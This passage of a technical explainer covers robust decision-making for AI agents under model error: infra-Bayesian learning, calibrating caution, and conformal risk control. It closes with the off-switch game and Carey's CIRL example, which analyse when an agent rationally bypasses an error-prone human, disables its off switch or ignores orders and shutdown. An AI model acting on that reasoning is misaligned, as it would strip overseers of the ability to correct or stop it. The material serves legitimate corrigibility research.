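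Suppose there are on average 800 leisure trips a day and 400 trips on the crossing road. Each light has a two-minute cycle, with red for b minutes on the beach road and c minutes on the cinema road. The crossing drivers have red whenever the others have green. A driver has a b/2 chance of meeting a red light of b minutes, and then waits b/2 minutes on average, which makes b²/4 overall. If B people drive to the beach and C to the cinema, the total wait in minutes is

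W = ¼ [b²B + c²C + 400(2 − b)² + 400(2 − c)²], where B + C averages 800.

If the two red lights differ in length, then in the worst case everyone takes the road with the longer one. Lengthening the shorter red light to match does no harm in that case and helps the crossing drivers. The best guarantee therefore has b = c, and the worst-case wait is then 200b² + 200(2 − b)². This is smallest at b = 1, where the total is 400 minutes however the residents divide their trips.

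An agent that relied on a full model could do better or much worse. After a sunny month, it might conclude that everyone always goes to the beach. If red lights must last between 0.5 and 1.5 minutes, its best setting would then be b = 2/3 and c = 1.5. The total wait is about 292 minutes when everyone goes to the beach and 653 when everyone goes to the cinema, which averages to about 472 if the two kinds of day are equally common.

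Under the regret formula, an agent that keeps both red lights at one minute has no regret, even in a year when everyone goes to the beach and it could have saved 108 minutes a day. The formula doesn't penalise the agent for missing a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes.

### How the agent learns which law holds

The traffic agent doesn't know the figures of 800 and 400 at the start. Kosoy's algorithm learns them by repeating three steps:

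1. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, find the one with the highest guaranteed value.
2. Take that hypothesis's best action repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that conflict with this average by more than chance would explain.

As long as the true hypothesis remains among the candidates, the selected hypothesis implies a reward of at least V*. If the outcomes fit the selected hypothesis, the agent earns about as much as that hypothesis implies. If they don't, the agent learns from the mismatch and discards the hypothesis. The agent therefore can't go on earning much less than V* for long.

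Kosoy proves that the regret grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general, because the game includes an ordinary bandit problem that has this limit. If a certain gap separates the hypotheses, the regret grows only logarithmically.

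The constant in the bound rises with the number of unknown parameters. It also rises when a law barely touches the range of possible outcomes, because a small error in estimating the law can then greatly change its worst case.

The proof requires laws that are equations, such as "leisure trips average 800", rather than inequalities, such as "leisure trips average at most 800". Kosoy constructs a family of inequality laws in D dimensions for which every learner's regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21, the exponent is 0.9, and a tenfold reduction in the average shortfall takes at least ten billion times as many rounds, ignoring constants. The coin agent's two ranges are also inequalities, but they are easy to tell apart because there are only two and they don't overlap. A richer class may not have either property.

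Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to more general observations and to problems with several steps per episode. Their examples include a household robot that can predict its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of distributions. They define a quantity that measures how much reward an agent must give up to gain information that separates the hypotheses. They use it to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power less than 1.

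For problems with a finite number of states and actions, the new regret bound grows as √T over T episodes, whereas the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it may only become better after many episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this happens after about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For linear robust bandits, the dependence on the number of dimensions improves from quadratic to linear.

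### Which versions a computer can run

Neither result shows that a computer could run the algorithm in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a learner that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. In this case, the possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved to about √T. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

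The learner gives each action the score

min over y of { r(x, y) + k d(x, y) },

where d(x, y) is small for outcomes like those it has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones, and k sets the strength of the penalty. It picks the action with the highest score and keeps taking it until the average outcome looks too unfamiliar. It then updates d and chooses again. It needs to do this only about log T times.

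Like the multiplier rule, the formula includes a penalty for moving away from what the agent expects. But the multiplier rule's baseline reflects what the designer or the agent believes is likely, whereas this learner starts with almost no record of outcomes. It fully counts a kind of bad outcome in its worst case only after something similar has happened.

Small changes to the problem make it much harder. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

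| Change to the special case | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions are mixtures of a short list of options | Still efficient, by a different method |
| Actions form a general shape with flat faces | NP-hard |
| Outcomes are probabilities over a list of events | NP-hard |
| Laws multiply the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters together | NP-hard |

In each of these hard cases, finding the action with the best guarantee is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. The traffic example falls outside the efficient case because waiting time isn't linear in the length of the lights. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as problems grow, so an agent might still solve small or well-behaved ones.

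### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that plans for the worst case can abandon its plan when it learns something new, as the agent with Ellsberg's three-colour urn did. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by remembering the value they expected from events that didn't happen.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments, but has no probabilities for which. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

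The best plan is always to say "tails", which earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Always naming the side that landed would earn 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Once the coin lands heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the agent considers only what can still happen, both answers have a worst case of 0, so a bonus of 0.1 for saying "heads" would make it abandon its plan.

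To prevent this, the agent stores two numbers with each model, a scale s and an offset b, and values an action at

s × (expected future utility) + b.

After an observation, the agent multiplies s by the probability the model gave to that observation. It also adds to b the average amount its plan would have earned in the cases now ruled out, multiplied by the probability of those cases. Here s falls from 1 to 0.5 in both environments. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in Copy or 0.5 in Reverse Heads, so b becomes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

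| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned, because the worst cases are the same ones it calculated before the toss. A final step rescales all the values together, which doesn't affect the ranking. If each set contains just one model, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

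The same method protects the urn agent. After paying for the ticket on black or yellow and learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent still counts what the ticket would have earned on yellow. Keeping the ticket is worth two thirds under every model, while swapping it for red could be worth as little as one third. The agent therefore refuses the trader's second offer.

The offsets depend on the agent's utility function and plan, so its stored state no longer records only its beliefs. Anyone who wanted a forecast from the agent would have to separate the probabilities from the offsets. If the designer changed the utility function, the agent would have to recompute the offsets.

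### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that updates in this way. It handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no lasting state. With a single model and no ambiguity, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

They then gave it two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change arbitrarily every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. This choice earns at most 0.3 less per round on average than the better arm, while always choosing the first can earn 0.5 less. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one combination of extreme values, so some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues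 acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all values in the range as equally likely would also choose the second. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first paid more often for a long time, so this test doesn't involve learning.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box based on its prediction of the agent's choice. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but the researchers had given it the accuracy and all the payoffs.

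In the most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is a trap because it also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to whether the world is risky, but uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives the reward more often. The experiment compares it with Bayesian agents that start out either 1% or 99% sure that the world is risky. It measures regret against the best policy for the actual world, the stricter standard.

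| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 610 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior suffered. Thompson sampling hardly helped that Bayesian agent. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent was too cautious. Its regret there was 39.6, and the two arms differ by 0.4 a round, so it took the worse arm 99 times. Because it avoided the better arm, it never gathered the evidence that the arm was safe.

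Pulling a trapped arm yields about 9.6 less on average than pulling the other arm. If an agent knows which arm gives rewards more often, avoiding that arm is better on average when the chance of a trap is above 4%. One of the two Bayesian priors is far above this threshold and the other is far below it. A prior of 10% would also have favoured caution. With traps in only 1% of worlds, always avoiding the arm that gives rewards more often would lose about 39.6 on average over a hundred rounds, while always pulling it would lose about 9.6. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

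### Optimism about hypotheses

The regret bounds still assume a form of realizability, since the true partial hypothesis must be in the class. If the coin lands heads half the time, both of the coin agent's ranges are wrong and the bounds guarantee nothing. The designer could add a hypothesis that allows any outcome and is therefore always true, but it guarantees only the payoff the agent can secure in every possible world. In the coin game, that payoff is the 0 from staying out. In a setting without such a safe action, the hypothesis guarantees nothing useful. Vaguer hypotheses are more likely to be true but give weaker guarantees, so the designer still has to choose what to leave unspecified, and the regress of sets remains.

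*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical review from 2023, concluded that the general guarantees then available were "pretty weak". Later bounds are much more specific, but they cover only problems that start afresh each round or episode. That restriction matters because the agent learns by acting on the hypothesis with the best guarantee, while assuming the worst within each hypothesis.

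Suppose a new action is guaranteed to earn 0.9 under one hypothesis but could lose 1,000 under another, while an ordinary action earns 0.5 under both. Kosoy's algorithm tries the new action first. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent may lose 1,000 or more before it learns to stop. Averaged over a million rounds, that loss is small, but if the first loss is permanent, there are no later rounds in which to make up for it. If both hypotheses had enough weight, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would keep them and either take the ordinary action or defer to its mentor.

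A designer could instead make every hypothesis allow for the danger, as Aryal and colleagues did with the trap. The agent then never experiments with the dangerous action, but it may also keep avoiding the action when it is harmless. The agent explores to learn which hypothesis is true, but it hedges against whatever a hypothesis leaves uncertain. Every hypothesis should therefore allow for irreversible dangers, unless a mentor can do the exploring. The designer has to recognise those dangers in advance.

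## Setting how much model error the agent should fear

After choosing which errors the agent should guard against, a designer still has to decide how strongly it should guard against them. In the coin game, an agent with λ = 0.3 bets on tails and an agent with λ = 0.5 stays out, and the multiplier rule doesn't determine which value to use. The designer can base the choice on how much data is available, how badly the agent's models have fitted that data, or the losses the agent has suffered.

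### Fearing only errors that the data could miss

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose that an agent should fear only models that are hard to tell apart from its baseline with the data it has. They wanted to know whether investors could reasonably be as fearful as stock returns seem to imply. Their method works as follows:

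1. Pick a λ and find the worst-case model.
2. Suppose that the baseline and the worst-case model are equally likely, and that a statistician picks whichever fits the data better. Calculate how often the statistician would be wrong, which is the detection error probability.
3. If this error rate is below a chosen target, the worst case is too easy to rule out, so lower λ. If the error rate is above the target, raise λ. Repeat until the two match.

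In the coin game with a baseline chance of heads of 0.4, setting λ to 0.405 raises the worst-case chance of heads to 0.6 for a bet on tails. A statistician trying to tell a 0.4 coin from a 0.6 coin would be wrong about 15% of the time after 25 tosses and about 2% of the time after 100. If the target error rate is 15%, this λ is right for 25 tosses but too high for 100. The table shows the λ that gives an error rate of 15% to 16% for different amounts of data.

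| Tosses | Worst-case chance of heads | λ | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.405 | Indifferent between tails and staying out |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.203 | Bet on tails |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.102 | Bet on tails |

Four times as much data roughly halves λ. This is sensible if the extra data support the baseline, but λ falls even if they don't, because the calculation uses only the two models and the number of tosses, not the results. The real coin lands heads about 60 times in 100. If the baseline were right, 100 tosses would produce 60 or more heads about once in 24,000 attempts. The method still lowers the agent's fear until the agent takes the losing bet.

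This problem didn't arise in the economists' earlier applications, because they assumed that the baseline was true and that the agent's doubts were "just in his head". Their agent also treats misspecification as permanent and doesn't use new data to improve its model, on the grounds that resolving its doubts would take too long to be worthwhile.

A value of λ that is moderate in one problem can be extreme in another. In one of Anderson and colleagues' models, a household decides how much of its income to save. A λ of about 8.8 is moderate there, because a statistician with 50 years of quarterly data would still be wrong 23% of the time. In the coin game, the same λ would make an agent act as though it were virtually certain to lose any bet. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a designer should use the error rate to reset λ for each environment.

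They acknowledge that their test is too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, assumes they are equally likely, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A safety designer would usually consider it worse to miss a real error than to fear an imaginary one.

### Letting fear follow the fit

Lanzani sets the concern parameter from the agent's record:

λ = (1/(ct)) × log(L_any / L_own).

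Here, t is the number of observations. L_own is the highest probability that any of the agent's models gives to the data, and L_any is the highest given by any model in a much wider comparison set. The designer chooses c, and a smaller c makes the agent more fearful. Unlike Bayesian updating, this formula also compares the agent's models with ones outside its model class.

In the coin game, the comparison set can include every possible chance of heads. The best-fitting chance is then the observed share of heads, and the average log-likelihood ratio is the relative entropy R(observed share||closest model). For the real coin, this ratio settles at R(0.6||0.4), about 0.081, so λ settles at 0.081/c. If c is below 0.2, λ stays above the break-even point of 0.405 and the agent stays out.

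If the 0.4 model is true, the average ratio goes to zero and the agent's fear falls with it. With c = 0.1, chance variation alone gives an average λ of about 0.05 after 100 tosses, low enough for the agent to bet. It then earns 0.2 a round, while an agent with a fixed λ above 0.405 would never bet.

Lanzani judges such rules by two standards, each with a small margin for error:

- A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what some action guarantees whatever happens. In the coin game, that is the 0 from staying out.
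- A rule is consistent if, whenever one of the agent's models is close enough to the truth, the agent does as well in the long run as the best action.

An expected-utility agent isn't safe, an agent that always applies the maxmin rule to its models isn't consistent, and a fixed λ can't ensure both properties. Lanzani proves that for any margin, some value of c makes the adjustable rule both safe and consistent, under two conditions. A single model must fit best whatever the agent does, and models that nearly agree about the results of one action must also nearly agree about the results of every other.

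The proof also shows why λ should follow the average ratio. Lanzani calls an agent lenient if its λ becomes negligible compared with the average ratio, so that it attributes persistent failures to chance. In the coin game, a lenient agent ends up betting on tails, as an agent with no fear of model error would. A demanding agent lets λ grow without limit as long as any misfit persists, for instance by dividing the total log ratio by √t instead of ct. If the true chance of heads were 0.41, an error of 0.01 would lead this agent to give up a bet worth 0.18 a round after about four million tosses. If behaviour settles while the models are wrong, a lenient agent settles on an action that maximises expected utility under the best-fitting models, while a demanding agent settles on a maxmin choice that allows for every outcome possible under its models.

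### Where a good or bad fit misleads the agent

The theorem guarantees that a suitable c exists for each decision problem, but no single c works for all of them. The next table shows what the coin agent does in the long run with c = 0.1.

| True chance of heads | λ | Agent's choice | Average payoff from betting on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.92 | Stay out | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0 | Bet on tails | 0.2 |
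| 0.45 | 0.05 | Bet on tails | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.46 | Stay out | −0.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | Stay out | −0.2 |

The agent makes the right choice in the last four rows. If the true chance were between 0.5 and about 0.54, it would still bet and lose up to 0.08 a round. A smaller c would prevent this.

In the first row, the 0.4 model is wrong in the agent's favour, since tails comes up even more often than the agent expects. But λ depends on the size of the misfit, not its direction, so the agent passes up a bet worth 0.6 a round. Every c that protects the agent from the 0.6 coin also makes it pass up this bet. This is a clear case of timidity, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because consistency applies only when one of the models is nearly right.

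Raising λ when the model fits badly can also make an existing bias worse. Lanzani describes a buyer who makes an offer to a seller who knows what the goods are worth. Sellers with better goods hold out for more, but the buyer believes that asking prices and quality are unrelated. The buyer therefore bids too low, without realising that a higher successful bid would bring better goods on average. Because the buyer's model fits the data badly, λ rises. Bidding nothing has a guaranteed payoff, so it looks better as the buyer's fear of model error grows, and the buyer moves closer to leaving the market.

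In other cases, fear of model error corrects a bias. People who assume their next earnings will be taxed at their average rate, when the actual rate is higher, tend to work more than is worthwhile. Tax bills they can't explain make them warier of relying on extra earnings, so they work less. In both examples, fear moves the agent towards the action whose payoff varies least, which helps only if the original bias pushed the agent away from that action.

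A model that fits the data perfectly can also lead to poor choices. The overconfident worker's predictions eventually match their actual output, so Lanzani's rule leaves them with no fear of model error, although they would do better with more effort. The theorem's first condition excludes this case because the best-fitting rate of return depends on the worker's effort. For the same reason, it excludes most problems in which an agent must try an action to learn about it.

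The designer must also choose the comparison set. If outcomes vary continuously, the set can't include every distribution, because a distribution concentrated on the past data points would always fit infinitely better than the agent's models. Lanzani's main proof assumes that the set includes the true distribution, which is a form of realizability. An alternative version requires only that some model in the set be closer to the true distribution than any of the agent's models.

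### Cycles of caution and boldness

An agent whose fear of model error depends on how well its model fits the data may never settle on one action, like the central bank that keeps switching between fixed and floating exchange rates. In another of Lanzani's examples, a central bank's model omits the fact that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The model predicts well only under conservative policy, so if c is small enough, the bank can't settle on either policy.

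A change to the coin game shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the agent sees the coin only when it bets. Rounds in which it stays out add nothing to the total log ratio but still count in the average, so λ falls until the agent bets again. Lanzani proves that if the share of time spent on each action converges, the resulting λ must make the agent indifferent between the actions it keeps using. Here, that λ is 0.405. An agent that bets in a fraction s of rounds has λ = 0.081s/c, so s = 5c. With c = 0.1, it bets in half of all rounds and loses an average of 0.1 per round.

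Lanzani notes that an agent close to indifference has little incentive to break the cycle. But that indifference reflects the agent's own valuations, and it still loses money each time it bets. If a bold phase could cause permanent harm, the agent would face that danger again in every cycle. A designer could average the model's fit separately for each action, so that quiet rounds don't reduce the agent's fear of an action it isn't taking. But the agent would then keep avoiding the action even if it became safe.

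### Adjusting caution after losses

A designer can also ignore the models' fit and respond directly to what goes wrong. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do this with a single setting, k, that makes the agent more cautious as it rises. In their own notation a larger setting usually means bolder behaviour, but the method is the same. After each round,

k_new = k_old + η × (loss − target),

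where the loss lies between 0 and 1, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With a target of 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises k by 0.095 and a round without loss lowers it by 0.005. The agent therefore needs 19 good rounds to undo the effect of one bad one.

Adding up the changes over T rounds gives

average loss = target + (k_final − k_start) / (ηT).

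The average can only stay far above the target if k keeps rising. But once k reaches a level k_safe at which the agent stops causing losses, it can't rise any further. If that level takes effect immediately, k can overshoot it by one step at most, so

average loss ≤ target + ((k_safe − k_start)/η + 1) / T.

This guarantee doesn't assume realizability, and it holds even if an adversary chooses what happens. But it requires a setting that keeps losses at or below the target, and Lekeufack and colleagues say finding one takes knowledge of the particular problem.

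In the coin game, staying out provides that setting. Let the loss be 1 for a lost bet, 0.5 for staying out and 0 for a win, with a target of 0.5. Let k be the agent's λ, starting at zero, and let η be 0.1. Each lost bet then raises λ by 0.05, and each win lowers it by 0.05. A negative λ counts as no fear. An agent that has settled on the 0.4 model stops betting on tails once it has lost nine more bets than it has won, because λ has then passed 0.405. On the real coin, that takes about 45 rounds on average. If the 0.4 model were true, the agent would have only a 2.6% chance of ever falling that far behind. If the coin landed heads only 20% of the time, the agent would almost certainly keep betting and earn an average of 0.6 a round, whereas Lanzani's rule would make it stop.

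Overman and Bayati use the same update to set the penalty in their system of overseers, and their analysis shows that it works less well when the overseers barely separate harmful actions from safe ones. Suppose a harmful action looks better to the agent than the safe default by at most 5 points. If the overseers' total scores for the two actions always differ by at least 2, a penalty strength of 2.5 is enough to stop the agent from choosing the harmful one. If the scores may differ by as little as 0.1, the strength might have to reach 50. With η = 0.1 and a starting strength of zero, the excess allowed by the bound falls to 5 percentage points after about 520 rounds in the first case and about 10,000 in the second. Losses discovered late add to the excess.

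### When an average is no protection

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from real video. They aimed to keep the robot an average of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The table shows some of the planners they tried in one scene.

| Planner | Average distance | Closest approach | Time to cross | Collision |
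|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Adjusts slowly (η = 50) | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | 20.0 s | Yes |
| Adjusts faster (η = 100) | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | 17.4 s | No |
| Always very cautious | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | Never arrives | No |

Every planner met the target, including the one that ignored people and hit someone. The average was the wrong thing to control, since keeping far from people most of the time doesn't make up for a collision. Adjusting caution still helped when the steps were large enough, and it got the robot across where constant caution didn't. But the researchers showed this by counting collisions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

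Even a low average loss can permit a catastrophe. A 1% target allows about 100 losses in 10,000 rounds, and if each has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal loss is 63%. Losses must also lie between 0 and 1, so if a disaster a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake counts as 1, the mistake counts as one millionth and barely changes the agent's caution.

If failure ends the process, the average payoff may be meaningless. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) argues that averaging over all outcomes requires inventing payoffs for the rounds that never take place. For example, an action that earns 1 a round and has a 1% chance each round of ending the process will look excellent until the process ends, but it has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. The paper points to the economist A. D. Roy's safety-first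 criterion of 1952, which minimises the probability of falling below a disaster level. Used alone, that criterion would give up any amount of ordinary benefit for a tiny reduction in risk, so a designer might prefer to cap the probability of disaster and maximise performance within that cap.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the stronger claim that monitoring and reacting can't reduce the risk of irreversible events, such as a payment that can't be recalled. It assumes that such an event takes no time, so the harm is done before anything can be detected, and that its probability depends only on which actions are available to the agent. That leaves only prevention, which means removing the action or delaying its effect. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. Where near misses usually come before disasters, a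 designer could count them as losses, and the agent would become more cautious before a disaster happened. Where disasters come without such warnings, the agent needs a limit that applies from the first round.

### Setting the limit before the agent acts

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) set the limit in advance, using records of a policy already known to be safe. A new policy can be at most a fixed number of times as likely as the safe one to take any given action. If the safe policy breaks a rule 1% of the time, a cap of five times keeps the new policy's violations to 5% or less. The records may justify a higher cap if they show that the actions the new policy favours rarely cause violations.

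Prinster and colleagues start from the safe policy, raise the cap gradually, and stop before the estimated risk, plus a margin, exceeds what the user will tolerate. Simply estimating the risk of many candidate policies and choosing the boldest that looks safe would favour candidates whose estimates happened to be too low. The gradual method controls the expected loss from the moment of deployment, so the agent doesn't have to cause harm before becoming cautious. However, the agent can't take actions that the safe policy never takes, and rare disasters may be missing from the records.

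*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses past tasks to choose the size of a robustness set. It fits a formula that predicts the size a task will need, then adds a margin based on how far the formula fell short on a separate group of past tasks. For the set to be too small at most 5% of the time, the designer needs at least 19 tasks in that second group. A failure rate of one in a thousand requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer, the procedure sets the size to infinity. It also assumes the new task is like another random draw from the same source as the old ones.

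### Weighing stakes against evidence

Raising the stakes makes a multiplier agent more cautious, just as raising λ does, but the calibration methods differ in how they handle this. Under the detection method, a designer would divide λ by ten if the bets were ten times as large, because this keeps the worst-case model and the error rate the same. The agent would then make the same choice at every scale.

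Lanzani's λ doesn't change with the stakes, so the agent is more cautious about large bets than small ones. With c = 0.1, it refuses to bet 1 or 10 on tails but accepts bets of 0.1 and loses 0.02 a round. To prevent this loss, the designer would have to lower c below 0.02. Lanzani regards the lack of a universal c as consistent with Watson and Holmes's principle that the effect of a wrong model depends on the decision it informs.

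Neither rule sets its level by how much harm an error could do. This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an action normally earns 1 but, under the agent's baseline model, has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. The agent has taken the action 100 times without a loss, and it can instead do nothing and earn 0. A multiplier agent refuses the action if λ is above about 0.0091.

- Under Lanzani's rule with c = 0.1, the baseline has fitted almost perfectly. λ is about 0.00001, and the agent goes ahead.
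- Under the detection method with a 15% target, 100 quiet rounds can't rule out a disaster chance of 1.2%. λ is about 0.0094, and the agent refuses.

If the true chance of disaster were 1%, the action would lose 9 a round on average, but 100 quiet rounds would still happen 37% of the time. Lanzani's rule responds to errors that have shown up in the data, while the detection method guards against errors that may not have shown up yet. A designer could calculate both values of λ and use the larger. The agent would then decline the bet on the real coin and refuse the risky action until it had more evidence. After 10,000 quiet rounds, the detection method's λ would fall to about 0.0048 and the agent would take the risky action.

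The stakes can also determine how much evidence the agent needs before it becomes less cautious. An action that earns 1 and might lose 1,000 is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is below about one in a thousand. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a disaster. If the loss is a million, it takes about three million. The same reasoning applies to β, the share of belief that a pessimistic agent must cover when it looks for a worst case. β should be higher when the possible harm is greater, so that the models the agent ignores have less total weight.

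More caution also means giving up more when the baseline is right. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) helps a designer weigh this tradeoff by estimating two quantities for each size of robustness set: how often the true outcome will fall outside the set, and how much worse the robust decision will be than the best one. The designer can then choose a point on the resulting curve based on how serious each kind of failure would be, instead of specifying a level of protection in advance. Estimating the curve requires past cases, which a designer won't have for a disaster that has never happened.

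## Testing whether doubt about the objective keeps the agent deferential

So far we have mostly assumed that the agent knows how good each outcome is and is unsure only about what its actions will lead to. But the designer may also have given it the wrong objective, and an agent that is certain of a wrong objective has a reason to stop people from correcting that objective. One proposal is to make the agent unsure of what people want, so that it gains by letting them decide. Whether this works depends on how the agent models the harm it might do and the person overseeing it.

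### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this proposal as a game between an agent and a human. The agent wants to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know the utility U of the action it is planning. It has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
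2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U lets the agent act only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as the other two options. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

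Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. A rational human would block the action in the bad case, so waiting is worth 9.

The agent gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch instead triggered at random in a fraction q of cases, waiting would be worth only 7(1 − q), and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

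The gain from waiting shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If its belief about U follows a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, waiting for a rational human to decide is worth about 1.1 more than acting. Halving the standard deviation reduces the gain to about 0.12.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good case contributes 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) to the value of waiting, and the bad case contributes 0.1 × (−20) × e, for a total of 9 − 11e. This is above 7, the value of acting immediately, only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human errs more often than that, the agent bypasses them.

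More generally, if the chance of harm is p, waiting beats acting when e is below 2p/(1 + p).

| Chance of harm | Value of acting | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% |

The agent waits for the human exactly when a refusal would change its decision. If p and e are both 0.1, a refusal raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.5, and the action is then worth −5. If p is 0.05 and e is still 0.1, a refusal raises the chance of harm only to 0.32. The action is still worth about 0.4, so the agent prefers to act without consulting the human.

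Some disobedience of this kind is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and find the same tension between the agent's doubt and the human's unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent has to estimate the human's utilities from what the human communicates. An agent facing an imperfectly rational human leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

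A designer could make the agent defer more by exaggerating its doubt, but this reduces the value the agent produces. Suppose the true chance of harm is 0.1, but the designer makes the agent believe it is 0.3, and the human errs 30% of the time. The agent then waits and produces an average value of 5.7, when acting would have produced 7. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

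### A prior that leaves out the harm

If the agent's prior gives the bad case zero probability, acting looks worth 10 and waiting for a human who errs with probability e looks worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes the agent act. In reality, acting is worth 7, and waiting is worth 7.9 if the human errs 10% of the time. Refusals can't correct the agent because it must attribute every refusal to human error.

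*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake could have this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's objective from their behaviour. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and gives orders, but the agent decides whether to follow them. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the agent's reward function turns the −50 into +54.

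The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of all cases the agent is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The human can't make up for this in the other cases, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch makes no difference, since an agent that expects at least 2 from continuing has no reason to accept being switched off, which is worth 0.

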